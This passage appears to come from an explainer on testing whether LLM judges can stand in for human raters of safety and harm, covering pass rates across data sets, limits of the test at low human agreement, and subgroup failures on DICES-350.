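Across 20 data sets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results depended far more on the task than on the model. No judge passed on Measuring Hate Speech, although in *Rating the Raters* the models' QWKs with the median person were substantial or almost perfect by Landis and Koch's labels. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their samples and prompts differed, but the contrast shows that it is much easier to get a high coefficient against a pooled rating than to pass a test of whether a model can replace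 a human rater.

Omar and colleagues could check the test on one data set, of labelled photographs, because the correct answers were known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, though labelling photographs is much more objective than judging harm.

Passing the test shows that the judge can replace one rater on a similar panel rating similar responses, but not that the panel's ratings are good. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is under 0.2. Below that level, a safety team would do better to rewrite the rubric or train its raters. The test also can't catch mistakes that the judge and the human raters share.

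A model can also pass against the whole panel but match some of its members poorly. On DICES-350, a data set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, human alpha was at the 0.2 limit, and four models passed with their best prompts. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters.

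A team should choose its margin and metric before seeing the results. Omar and colleagues' procedure works with other measures of agreement, so a team that cares most about severe harm could use a version of alpha with larger distances near the top of the scale. With the standard distances, a judge that misses a few of the worst responses may lower alpha by less than the margin and still pass.
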